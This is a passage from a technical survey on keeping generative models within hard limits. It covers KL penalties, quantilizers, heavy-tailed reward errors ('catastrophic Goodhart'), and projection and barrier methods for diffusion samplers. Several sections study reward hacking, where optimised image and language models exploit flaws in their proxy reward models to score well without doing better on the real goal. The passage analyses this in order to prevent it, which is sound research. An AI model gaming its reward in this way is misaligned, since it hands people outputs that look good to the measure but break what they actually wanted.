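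The size of a KL budget is easy to misjudge. KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Developers also commonly average it over prompts, which can hide a large change on a few prompts, just as an average violation rate can. An average of 0.1 nats could consist of 10 nats on 1% of the prompts and none on the rest. On that 1%, the bound allows a violation rate of about 76%.

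When the prompt is optimised instead of the model, none of the three restraints applies unless someone adds it. A program that repeatedly rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions changes the chatbot's output. Wahi notes that capping the length of those instructions gives no useful numerical bound on the KL divergence. One added line can change behaviour substantially, while a long addition may change it little.

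These figures are all worst cases. Optimisation makes violating outputs rarer if they score badly, and a good proxy may give low scores to the violations its designers thought of, but a guarantee also has to cover the ones they missed.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the cap on the probability ratio to design "quantilizers", which she described in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motive for the design using the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market. If the goal does not mention market crashes, an agent that maximises it has no reason to avoid causing one.

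A quantilizer ranks the reference model's outputs by the proxy reward and samples from the top share, in proportion to the outputs' original probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10%, so no output becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference model. Its violation rate is therefore at most ten times the reference model's, even for a limit that nobody wrote down. The same bound holds for the expected value of any measure of harm that is never negative, and the violation rate is the case where an output scores 1 if it breaks the limit and 0 otherwise.

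An engineer can build an approximate quantilizer from samples.

1. Draw N outputs from the reference model.
2. Keep the k outputs with the highest proxy reward.
3. Return one of these k at random.

On average, N·p of the draws violate the limit. Even if all of them are among the k that are kept, the chance of returning a violating output is at most N·p/k. Best-of-n is the case where k is 1. Drawing 4,030 outputs and keeping ten gives the same bound as best-of-403 but takes ten times as many samples.

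The extra draws lead to a better score. Among all models that stay within a given cap M, the exact quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward, because it gives the highest-scoring outputs all the extra probability that the cap permits. With M at 403, an average of about 0.12% of the reference model's outputs would outscore the one the quantilizer returns, compared with about 0.25% for best-of-403.

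The guarantee depends on the reference model already being good enough. If 1% of a planner's paths cut through the pillar and these are also the shortest, a quantilizer that picks from the shortest 1% returns only those paths. The post *when to use quantilization* defends the underlying assumption with the example of a teacher who both demonstrates a task and writes its reward. The teacher may forget some failures when writing the reward, but should not forget the mistakes they often make. The post adds that if the forgotten cost can take any form, the quantilizer gives the best lower bound on true value.

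The cap also applies to each decision separately, so the risk adds up over many decisions. It limits good outputs as much as bad ones. A brilliant design that the reference model produces once in a million attempts remains rare under a cap of 403. This is a serious drawback when the reason for optimising a model is that it almost never succeeds. A hard constraint avoids this drawback because it doesn't limit how likely the optimiser can make feasible outputs.

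### What a KL penalty converges to

Developers more often subtract the KL divergence from the reward than cap the probability ratio. They train the model to maximise

average of R(x) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where R is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The same objective appears outside text and images. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* uses it to keep a protein model close to the distribution that supplied its feedback data.

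The best possible model under this objective has an exact form. Define

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β)/Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the objective turns it into β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only if π and π* are the same, so π* is the optimum. Each output's original probability is multiplied by exp(R/β), and then everything is rescaled.

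He and colleagues use this formula to explain reward hacking. If two images are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability after optimisation depends only on the difference between their proxy rewards. When the worse image has the higher proxy reward, the optimal model is more likely to generate it, by a factor exponential in that difference.

Suppose that breaking the limit raises the reward by 1.5 more than the penalty lowers it, that all other outputs score the same, and that β is 0.1. Optimisation then multiplies the violation's probability by exp(15), or about 3.3 million, before rescaling. If the violation began at one in a million, it now has a weight of 3.3 against a weight of 1 for everything else, so its probability is about 77%. The optimised model is then about 10 nats from the reference model, which subtracts 1.0 from the objective, but the violations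 add an average of 1.15.

The violation rate is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.2 lowers the rate to about 0.2%, while halving it to 0.05 makes a violation almost certain. As with a fixed penalty coefficient, engineers rarely know a safe value in advance, because here it depends on the largest gain a violation can bring.

Raising the penalty on the violation helps in the same gradual way. With β at 0.1, once violations are rare, each further 0.69 of penalty makes them a thousand times rarer, but no finite penalty brings the rate to zero. A hard constraint corresponds to an infinite penalty. The factor exp(R/β) is then zero for every output that breaks the limit, and the optimum becomes

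π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(R(x)/β)/Z if x is feasible, and 0 otherwise

with Z now added up over feasible outputs only. The size of the reward error no longer matters, because zero times any finite gain is zero. In the illustration, the constrained optimum is just the reference model with its violations removed, about a millionth of a nat away. In a standard language model, the sampler has to impose these zeros, because training does not produce them.

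Best-of-n and the KL-penalised optimum are closely related, so the gap between their guarantees can seem paradoxical. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the two distributions become close for long outputs if n grows exponentially with the length. The result assumes that the tokens are independent, or that the output follows a Markov process and meets some mild conditions. For short outputs, how closely the distributions match depends on the reward. For example, they are identical if the reference model draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and the reward is a suitable multiple of that number's logarithm.

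That reward has a maximum, which outputs near 1 approach smoothly, and no rare output scores far above the rest. An exploit does score far above the rest. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so the size of the exploit's lead over the next-best candidate has no effect. The KL-penalised optimum favours the exploit exponentially more as that lead grows. Best-of-n is therefore safer when a proxy ranks outputs roughly correctly but its extreme values are untrustworthy.

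### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

Sometimes an exploit does not need much KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. It then analyses the case where the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve.

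Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The construction slightly raises the probability of extreme outputs. Suppose the reward exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t². An optimiser can raise the probability of rewards above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The average reward then rises from 2 to about 22, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Nearly all outputs are unchanged, so if the extra reward is pure error, the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

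When the tails are light, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in average reward, and the gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty by lowering β towards zero raises the average true value of the penalised optimum without bound.

The difference also appears without KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues study a system that accepts only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which is equivalent to a quantilizer whose share shrinks as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails than true value does, the average true value of the accepted outputs falls back to that of the reference model as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's cap on costs still holds for any fixed share, but selection no longer raises average true value.

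To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat with the larger one, Starling. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also ran an adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences. A model that returned the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, yet would be about 13 nats from the original model, because the original is so unlikely to produce that sequence.

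These results suggest that the reward models were not vulnerable to this failure, but they don't rule out other failures. Light-tailed rewards are strong evidence, but not proof, of light-tailed errors. The theorems that guarantee good outcomes also require the errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption.

They recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward, which prevents the catastrophe they describe but does not prevent violations of a hard constraint. The violation that rose to 77% above needed a net gain of only 1.5, well within the range of a bounded reward. The average true value can also stay high while one output in every thousand violates the constraint.

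Kwa and colleagues are also wary of the common practice of adjusting β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target. They expect, but do not prove, that an optimiser with capped KL divergence will gain almost no true value when errors are heavy-tailed. In their toy model, the optimiser can change the quality of ordinary answers, the frequency of exploits and the severity of exploits. Once the proxy reward is large, the optimiser gains more by giving up quality to make exploits more severe than by making them less frequent.

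### What experiments have found

According to Kwa and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found the classic pattern in language models in 2023: performance on the true objective starts to fall if the KL divergence grows too large while the proxy is imperfect. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues later identified four possible courses for the true reward as selection becomes stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An engineer therefore can't tell from an imperfect proxy alone when to stop optimising.

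*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) derives the extreme case for diffusion models. A model that can represent any distribution, and is trained only to maximise average reward, puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. The proof assumes nothing about the training algorithm. If the highest-scoring image breaks the limit, every output for that prompt does too.

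Real training stops before that point, but outputs still narrow visibly. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues) describes models that achieve high automated scores by converging on a single style or on overexposed pictures. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) shows two earlier methods drifting towards cartoonish, over-saturated images as the reward rises. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier methods for using the same constant in the objective for every prompt, although the highest reward an image can reach varies by prompt.

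Comparisons of remedies for reward hacking are only fair at equal reward, because a method that barely changes the model will show little hacking but also gain little reward. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) therefore trained models with several methods until their images reached an aesthetic score of about 7, then compared the images. Two existing methods produced saturated styles and backgrounds, while the method under test produced more varied images that matched their prompts better.

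In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) compared runs with and without the KL penalty. The penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but when the runs reached comparable rewards, their images showed similar hacking. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how fast the optimisation proceeds. They judged the hacking by looking at images and did not measure its rate, but their conclusion is consistent with the formula for the optimum, where the exponential factor contains the proxy reward and no term that distinguishes real improvements from exploits.

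He and colleagues view the KL penalty more favourably, saying that it can prevent the most egregious hacking, though it slows training and leaves little exploration. The two accounts are compatible, because a strong enough penalty prevents hacking by keeping the model from reaching high rewards at all. In a small experiment by He and colleagues, where the model had to find several separate clusters of high-reward points, a large penalty weight β kept the reward from rising and a small one made the model collapse.

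Their method, GARDO, applies the penalty selectively. For each image in a batch, GARDO computes the share of the other images that score lower on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share that score lower on two other reward models. A large difference suggests that the proxy is overrating the image. He and colleagues report that penalising only the images with the largest differences, about 10% of each batch, was enough to prevent reward hacking. The signal is useful as long as the reward models do not all overrate the same images.

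GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. Without this, an excellent image that was very rare under the original model would stay rare. But the replacements also remove any fixed bound on how far the model can move from where it started. If each stage let a violation become ten times more likely, six stages could take it from one in a million to near certainty. With the penalty switched off for most images, even the distance the model moves within one stage has no explicit limit. Anyone who relies on a violation rate measured on the original model would have to measure it again after every replacement.

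GenEval automatically checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. Liang, Zhang and Yang's method raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's GenEval score from 0.20 to 0.98, but training on GenEval alone often left images with simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. Adding a reward based on human preferences gave richer scenes and delayed reward hacking, but the model could still come to rely on shortcuts after enough training. Liang and colleagues recommend stopping training early as a safeguard, which requires someone to notice the problem in time.

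Training only some of the denoising steps also seems to help, though researchers disagree about which ones. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, apply the preference reward only to the middle steps. They argue that early steps are too noisy to deserve credit for the final score, and that late steps can only exaggerate details. At equal aesthetic scores, their method did better than its competitors on measures of fidelity, diversity and richness. Neupane and colleagues argue that early steps should be trained, because changes there have the greatest effect on the image. They start with a few early steps and add more later, because they argue that an optimiser with fewer steps to adjust has fewer ways to find a degenerate solution. Both teams report better results than earlier methods, so the evidence for restricting the training is clearer than the evidence for either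 choice of steps.

Optimisation can also happen after training, when a program adjusts the starting noise until the finished image scores well. *MIRA* (2025) proves that keeping the adjusted noise close to ordinary noise does not reliably restrain this optimisation, because two starting points can be close while the image distributions they lead to are far apart. *MIRA* therefore regularises the distribution of the images themselves. A cap on likelihood ratios also has to apply to that distribution, since a bound on the noise does not constrain q.

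In most of these experiments, researchers test their own method against older ones. The experiments measure image quality and diversity, and they give good reasons to combine regularisation with several rewards and early stopping. They do not measure how often a rare, forbidden output appears, so they cannot replace a bound on that frequency.

### Optimising inside a hard limit

Some researchers now constrain the goals instead of weighting them. *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (2025) replaces hand-set weights with constraints, much like the Lagrangian methods. Li, Alim and Azizan (2025), in *HardFlow*, go further and enforce the limit on each generated sample. They cite Zhang and colleagues' *Aligning text-to-image diffusion models with constrained reinforcement learning* (2025) as evidence that explicit hard constraints are effective against overoptimisation.

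In Li and colleagues' own image-editing experiment, a reward conflicts with a limit. A model trained on celebrity portraits edited photographs to match prompts such as "A photo of an angry face." The reward was the CLIP score, a measure of how well an image matches a text. A large edit can raise this score by turning the person into someone else, so the researchers capped LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, at 0.06. They tested 200 photographs with five prompts each.

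| Method | Edits within the limit | Average CLIP score | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance, no limit | 0% | 0.304 | 132 |
| OC-Flow, no limit | 3.3% | 0.322 | 158 |
| Relaxed projection with guidance | 93.9% | 0.296 | 129 |
| HardFlow | 100% | 0.317 | 51 |

When the limit was not enforced, almost every edit exceeded it, and some appeared to change the person's gender. HardFlow kept every edit within the limit, and its CLIP score was only 0.005 lower than that of the best unrestricted method, so most of the excess change had not improved the score.

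The 100% is a test result. HardFlow's solver runs for a fixed number of iterations, and the experiment doesn't prove that it always finds a feasible image in that time.

Edits made with the relaxed projection method had decent CLIP scores and stayed well below the LPIPS ceiling on average, yet the pictures looked much worse. Li and colleagues suspect reward hacking, and suggest it may happen because the method constrains the half-finished images instead of the final one.

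## Projecting outputs onto the feasible set

Projection replaces an output that violates the constraint with the nearest output that satisfies it. The replacement is feasible whatever the original was, so the method needs no assumptions about the reward, the prompt or the training data. It needs a solver that can find the nearest feasible point. Even with a perfect solver, the corrected outputs may look quite different from the feasible outputs the model would have produced on its own.

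### The nearest feasible point

For a feasible set C, the projection of x is the solution of

minimise ‖y − x‖² over all y in C

where ‖y − x‖ is the straight-line distance between two arrays of numbers. Some projections have a simple formula. A robot position 0.4 metres from the pillar's centre moves straight outwards until it is 1 metre away. If the n cells of a simulated fluid must contain a fixed total mass, the projection divides the shortfall by n and adds that amount to every cell.

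If C is convex and includes its boundary, the point of C nearest to x is unique. If two points of C were equally near to x, their midpoint would also be in C and would be nearer. Standard solvers converge to the nearest point under mild conditions.

A non-convex feasible set can have several points equally near to an output. For example, if positions must stay outside a circular pillar, the pillar's centre is equally far from every point on its edge, and a tiny shift decides which side the projected position ends up on. Projecting a whole path is harder, because the line between two corrected waypoints can still cross the pillar. A solver that improves the path in small steps may stop at one that still crosses the pillar, or at a feasible path much farther from the original than necessary.

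A rule that fixes the share of dark pixels in an image of sandstone is not convex, although *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching* (Christopher, Warner and Fioretto, 2026) describes it as convex. An image that is dark on the left half and one that is dark on the right half both have 50% dark pixels, but their average is a uniform grey with no dark pixels. The nearest compliant image is still easy to compute to any precision, by sorting the pixels and changing those closest to the threshold, so the guarantee depends on that procedure and not on a theorem about convex sets.

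When a projection has no formula, the neuro-symbolic diffusion of Christopher and colleagues computes it with the augmented Lagrangian method. Let v(y) be the amount by which y breaks the limit, or 0 if y is feasible.

1. Start at y = x, with multiplier λ and penalty strength μ.
2. Take several gradient steps to reduce ‖y − x‖² + λ·v(y) + (μ/2)·v(y)².
3. Replace λ with λ + μ·v(y), and increase μ up to a cap.
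4. Stop if v(y) is below a tolerance δ or the maximum number of rounds has passed. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If C is convex and some point satisfies the limits strictly, this method converges to the projection. A program that stops at step 4 can still leave a violation of up to δ. If it runs out of rounds first, the violation can be any size. The final check and safe default described earlier catch these failures, even when an attacker chose the input to make the solver fail.

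For text, Christopher and colleagues measure distance as the KL divergence between tables of token probabilities and require the most likely tokens to form a permitted sequence. Choosing the most likely token has no useful gradient, so their solver uses a smooth approximation of that choice.

### Projecting once, at the end

The simplest method leaves the sampler alone.

1. Run the sampler as usual to obtain x.
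2. Return the projection of x.

Projection with an exact solver makes every output feasible, but it can give many outputs the same value. Suppose a model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution and the limit is x ≥ 1. Projection keeps the 16% of outputs that are already feasible and moves the other 84% to exactly 1, so the mean output is 1.08. Discarding infeasible outputs and drawing again would also satisfy the limit every time, but the mean would be 1.53 and practically no output would be exactly 1.

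Projecting onto a convex set at least never increases the Wasserstein distance between the output distribution and the right one. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Liang and colleagues, who developed chance-constrained flow matching, attribute the result to Blanke and colleagues' *Strictly constrained generative modeling via split augmented Langevin sampling*. We can see why it holds by pairing each raw output with a feasible target so that the total movement is as small as possible. Projection cannot take any output further from its target, because the target is already in the convex set.

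Projection also reduces quality in experiments. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (Christopher, Baek and Fioretto) measures this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. In videos of a falling object, a model without projection had an FID of 22.5. Projecting only at the end put the object in exactly the right place but damaged the picture, raising the FID to 52.5. Projecting after every denoising step was just as precise, with an FID of 26.5.

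Projecting only the final output can also fail to produce a feasible result when the set isn't convex. On two maps with obstacles that were absent from the training data, a diffusion planner found collision-free paths in 77.1% and 53.3% of attempts. Passing its paths to an optimiser left both rates unchanged. When Christopher and colleagues projected after every step, a single attempt succeeded every time on both maps, with paths of similar length. This is strong evidence that the solver's starting point matters, but it covers only two maps and does not prove that the solver always succeeds.

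### Projecting after every denoising step

The method in that comparison is projected diffusion. It uses the network's estimate of the score, which is the direction in which the log-probability of the current array rises fastest.

1. Start with random noise x at the highest noise level.
2. Move x by γ times the score and add random noise of size √(2γ).
3. Replace x with its projection onto C.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then lower the noise level and the step size γ.
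5. Return x after the lowest noise level.

Christopher and colleagues guarantee feasibility for convex sets, but this guarantee relies only on the last projection, so it is no stronger than the guarantee for projecting once at the end. The earlier projections are meant to improve output quality. Under further convexity assumptions, Christopher and colleagues prove that, after enough iterations, the average correction needed is no larger for a step that starts from a projected point than for one that starts from an unprojected point.

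Repeating the projection can undo much of the pile-up at the boundary, because the noise in step 2 lets an output move off the boundary again. In the example with the limit x ≥ 1, if the sampler runs for a long time at the final noise level with a fixed γ, the share of outputs exactly at 1 settles near 1.5·√γ. That is about 15% for γ = 0.01 and 1.5% for γ = 0.0001, compared with 84% for one projection at the end.

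Projecting earlier in the process can do harm. Flow matching usually builds its training paths by mixing noise with a finished output, so the halfway point is half of each. In the same example, about two thirds of the paths that correctly end above 1 are still below 1 at the halfway point. Projecting them to 1 at that point changes paths that needed no correction.

Liang and colleagues measured this distortion in two dimensions, where they knew the correct answer. Their feasible set was two vertical lines, and about 23% of the outputs should have landed on one of them. Projection at the end put about 15% there. Projection at every step was off by 23 percentage points, as large an error as putting no outputs on that line. The Wasserstein distance from the correct distribution was 1.03 with projection at every step and 0.67 with projection at the end.

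Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe found even worse results on nonlinear equality constraints, for which projected diffusion has no convexity guarantee. In their two-dimensional tests, only 1.4% of its outputs met the tolerance. They also pooled generated and correct samples and linked each point to its nearest neighbours. If the two distributions matched, half of the links would connect a generated point to a correct one, but for projected diffusion only 0.2% did.

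### Projecting the predicted output

The limit is meant to apply to the finished output, which the denoiser can estimate at every noise level. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's Predict-Project-Renoise method uses this estimate as follows.

1. Take an ordinary denoising step to reach x.
2. Adjust x until the denoiser's prediction from x satisfies the limit as closely as the solver can manage.
3. Add fresh noise to that prediction, which returns it to the current noise level.
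4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 M times, then continue with the next denoising step.

Step 2 changes the noisy array instead of correcting the prediction directly. An experiment with the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic waves, shows why this helps. The constraint applied to three of the 128 moments in each simulated trajectory. Correcting the prediction directly produced trajectories with sharp jumps. When the solver changed the noisy array instead, the denoiser adjusted the rest of the trajectory to fit. This method takes more computation because the solver needs gradients through the denoiser.

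Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe justify the fresh noise in step 3 by analysing an idealised version of the algorithm, which draws a feasible finished output at random, with the correct probabilities given x, and then adds noise to it. They prove that repeating these two operations leads to the correct constrained distribution at that noise level, from any starting distribution. The real algorithm replaces the random draw with a single corrected prediction. More repetitions reduce one part of the resulting error exponentially. The rest remains, but it is small when only one feasible output is plausible given x.

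The method met the tolerance in 82.7% of trajectories and 79.0% of the two-dimensional tests, compared with 1.0% and 31.6% for the next best methods. But in two dimensions it scored 0.375 on the neighbour test, where 0.5 is ideal, and two faster methods did about as well, so its main advantage there was feasibility. Without a final check, about one output in five would still miss the tolerance.

The algorithm handles only equality constraints with usable gradients, but it scales to large problems. On a global weather model whose states contain about 100 million numbers, it had lower constraint violations than the methods it was compared with. The constraint applied to the decoded weather state, so the solver had to work through a decoder.

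### Fitting proteins around a molecule

Proteins are a difficult test because moving one atom can break the bonds around it. In *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints*, Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) modified RFdiffusion, a widely used generator of protein backbones. In one task, every atom had to stay inside a box but outside a cone reserved for another molecule. They called a structure usable if it met these limits and was physically realistic.

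| Method | Within the limits | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion without enforcement | 0% | 0% |
| Guidance with recentring | 27.4% | 24.2% |
| Projection at every step, box and cone only | 100% | 0% |
| Projection at every step, with local geometry | Never converged | 0% |
| Projection of the predicted structure | 100% | 97.8% |

When the box and cone were the only constraints, projecting at each step piled atoms up on the boundaries, and the structures were all feasible but unrealistic. After the researchers added constraints on bond lengths and other local geometry, the solver didn't converge for any sample at any step.

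The successful method predicts the finished structure, corrects it and adds noise again. The box and cone are simple enough that a formula gives each atom's nearest permitted position. The method moves helices and sheets as rigid pieces, and the flexible links between them absorb the displacement. The method also uses guidance and recentring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of projecting the prediction.

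The correction can be gradual. If x̂ is the prediction and dist(y) is the distance from y to the feasible set, the algorithm minimises

‖y − x̂‖²/(2η) + (λ/2)·dist(y)²

A larger η gives the prediction less weight, and a larger λ enforces the limit more strongly. An exact minimiser's distance from the feasible set is the prediction's distance divided by 1 + λη. If λη is 99, a violation of 1 ångström shrinks to 0.01 ångström. Only an infinite λ removes the violation completely, making the correction an exact projection. Christopher and colleagues use an infinite λ at the last step.

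A second task required hydrogen bonds between a new piece of protein and a short peptide, with tight tolerances on their lengths and angles. The local and global limits conflict, so the algorithm uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the structure. One follows the local chemistry and stays near the prediction, while the other forms the required bonds. After each update, the algorithm adds the difference between the copies to a running total, which pulls them together in the next round.

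None of the roughly 93,000 structures from the three comparison methods met the bonding limits. With ADMM, all structures met them, but only 21.0% were usable. One round of ADMM per denoising step worked best. On one of the easier targets, 80% of structures were usable with one round and 40.7% with three, because the stronger correction interfered with sheet formation. Across all targets, one usable structure took an average of about 15.6 hours on a slice of a graphics processor.

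The theory behind both tasks assumes that points close to the feasible set have a unique nearest feasible point. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that protein constraints may not satisfy this assumption. Their 100% rates are therefore experimental results, although an exact formula supports the final step for the box and cone.

### Loosening the limit while the output is noisy

Chance-constrained flow matching still projects the noisy array, but onto a larger set that shrinks to C by the end. Let time run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished output). On a straight path, the state is x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, so the finished output is

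x₁ = (x_t − (1 − t)·x₀)/t

Earlier corrections have moved the state off its original path, so the algorithm replaces x₀ with a fresh random draw Z. It then requires x₁ to be feasible with probability at least α = tⁿ/2. This requirement tightens as t increases, and the designer can delay the tightening by choosing a larger n.

For linear limits and normally distributed noise, this requirement has an exact formula. With the limit x ≥ 1 and n = 1, the algorithm projects onto x ≥ −1.38 at t = 0.1, x ≥ 0.16 at t = 0.5 and x ≥ 0.89 at t = 0.9. At t = 1, the randomness disappears and the set is exactly x ≥ 1. If the limit is nonlinear in the noise, the algorithm uses a linear approximation until t = 1.

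The feasibility guarantee again comes from the last projection, which has to be exact. Liang and colleagues also bound how far the corrections can move the output from what the unconstrained sampler would have produced. Early corrections have more weight in this bound because later steps can amplify them. With 100 steps and a velocity that changes by at most three units per unit of distance, the first correction has a weight of about 19 and the last a weight of 1.

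In the test with two lines, the method reduced the Wasserstein distance to 0.41 and the error in the share to 2.5 percentage points. Liang and colleagues also applied it to the two physical systems they had used to test penalty guidance. The table gives the squared error of the average generated solution. Physics-constrained flow matching (PCFM) projects a predicted output and then returns to the noisy path.

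| Method | Reaction–diffusion | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| Projection at every step | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| PCFM | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| Chance-constrained flow matching | 0.033 | 0.08 |

All three projection methods satisfied every constraint to within rounding error. Stepwise projection increased the error on one system and reduced it on the other, so its effect on error depends on the problem and is hard to predict from the feasibility rate, which was perfect on both systems.

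The guarantee no longer holds if the solver uses an approximation of the constraint. Liang and colleagues approximated the constraints for speed in their drug-docking test. With one candidate and two steps, 47.7% of the new method's predictions were physically plausible, compared with 19.5% for stepwise projection. With ten candidates and ten steps, the new method reached 85.0%, so about one prediction in seven was still implausible.

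Blanke and colleagues' split augmented Langevin sampling also moves the sample toward the feasible set gradually. It links the sample to a second copy that must be feasible, much as ADMM does, while the random steps continue. Christopher and colleagues cite Blanke and colleagues for the finding that projecting intermediate states biases a sampler by concentrating samples near the boundary. None of these methods has a proof that a practical diffusion sampler reproduces the correct constrained distribution, and Liang and colleagues leave that question open for their own method.

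### Training with the projection included

An ordinary flow-matching model learns to make accurate predictions before projection. Two predictions can be equally far from the correct output and yet end up at very different distances from it once projected. Christopher and colleagues therefore train the network on the error that remains after projection:

loss = ‖P(x₀ + v) − x₁‖²

Here P is the projection, x₀ is the starting noise, v is the network's predicted velocity and x₁ is the training example. The solver runs for a fixed number of steps, and training computes gradients through all of them.

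With the same sampler, this training gave a 29% lower error in the average solution than PCFM for a reaction–diffusion equation and a 2% lower error for fluid flow. The error was 47% higher in one of two tests on Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves. On wind data, violations of a required correlation pattern fell by a factor of about 13, but the error in the variance rose by 13%. The researchers suggest that the model may avoid highly variable outputs because such outputs make the projection unstable.

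This training can improve the outputs, but it adds nothing to the guarantee, which still depends on the projection during sampling. The network may also learn slowly from some mistakes. If the limit is x ≥ 1 and the model predicts 0.5 when the correct output is 1.5, the exact projection is 1. A slightly better prediction of 0.6 also projects to 1, so it does not lower the loss. Starting from an ordinary trained model should reduce this problem, and Christopher and colleagues already recommend doing so because it shortens training.

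### Adding a reward

HardFlow, which kept every edited portrait within its limit in the earlier experiment, combines projection with optimisation. Li and colleagues start from the control problem of finding the smallest changes to the sampler's path that lead to a feasible output with a low objective value. Solving for the whole path at once would take too much computation, so the algorithm plans one step at a time.

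1. Take an ordinary step and predict the finished output from the new state.
2. Find the feasible output that minimises the cost plus a weighted squared distance from that prediction.
3. Combine this output with the predicted starting noise to obtain the next intermediate state.
4. Repeat until the last step, and return the output found in step 2.

Without a cost function, step 2 is an ordinary projection. Li and colleagues prove that the final output is feasible whenever the feasible set is not empty. The proof assumes that the solver succeeds in step 2, at least the last time it runs. For a non-convex set, this can be as hard as finding a feasible output in the first place.

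### Why outputs gather at the boundary

The reward, as well as projection, can push outputs to the edge of the feasible set. If the reward keeps rising towards the forbidden side, the best permitted output is on the boundary. For example, the shortest path around the pillar touches the circle at exactly 1 metre. This happens even with a sampler that reproduces the constrained distribution perfectly.

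In the normal example, a correct sampler places about 14% of its outputs between 1 and 1.1. Suppose an optimiser's reward, divided by the strength of the KL penalty, is −20x, so smaller values score higher. The constrained optimum from the previous section then places about 88% of its outputs there. A small error that would rarely cause a violation in ordinary outputs can now cause one most of the time.

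A safety margin protects against such errors if they have a known bound. Suppose the solver can leave the path up to 1 centimetre too close to the pillar, and the wheels can stray up to 3 centimetres from the planned line. If the system plans for a distance of 1.04 metres, the robot's centre stays at least 1 metre away. The margin has to cover the sum of the errors, because optimisation can find cases where they add up.

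The margin's effect depends on the map. For a robot travelling between two points that are 5 metres from the pillar on opposite sides, raising the limit from 1 metre to 1.04 adds less than 2 centimetres to a 10-metre path. But if two pillars have their centres 2.05 metres apart, the larger limit stops the robot from passing between them, even though a robot with no error could do so safely under the 1-metre limit. An equality constraint cannot have a margin, so the tolerance has to be part of the limit.

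## Steering generation with barrier functions

Barrier methods restrict each sampling step so that an output already inside the limit stays inside, whereas projection repairs the output after the step. In theory, the barrier guarantee holds for any reward, prompt or training data. Implementations give a weaker guarantee because they approximate the condition in the proof, and a robot may not follow the plan they produce.

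### Noise that cannot leave the domain

In *Diffusion Models for Constrained Domains* (2023), Fishman and colleagues described two noising processes with built-in limits for domains defined by inequalities, such as the permitted range of a robot's joint angles.

Reflected diffusion folds back any step that crosses the boundary. If x must stay between −1 and 1, a step that would end at 1.05 ends at 0.95 instead.

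Log-barrier diffusion shrinks the noise near the boundary. The log barrier, −ln h(x), grows without bound as h(x) falls to 0. For h(x) = 1 − x², dividing the noise by the square root of the barrier's second derivative gives a relative noise size of 0.71 at x = 0, 0.10 at x = 0.9 and 0.01 at x = 0.99. In continuous time, the process never reaches the boundary. A program takes finite steps, but with Δt = 0.01 a point close to the boundary is still about ten standard deviations from it, so the noise will practically never carry it across.

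The network has to learn to reverse this kind of noise, so each new limit requires training a new model. That is impractical for a robot that enters a different room every day. Control barrier functions avoid retraining by correcting the steps of an existing model.

### The condition on each step

In a barrier method, the function h that defines the feasible set, or safe set, also restricts each step. The sampler or robot may take a step from x to x_next only if

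h(x_next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h(x)

The designer chooses the positive number α so that αΔt is at most 1. If αΔt is 0.1, for example, h can fall by at most 10% in one step. An output can then approach the boundary more and more slowly but cannot cross it. Engineers call h a control barrier function if, from every point in the safe set, some available correction meets the condition.

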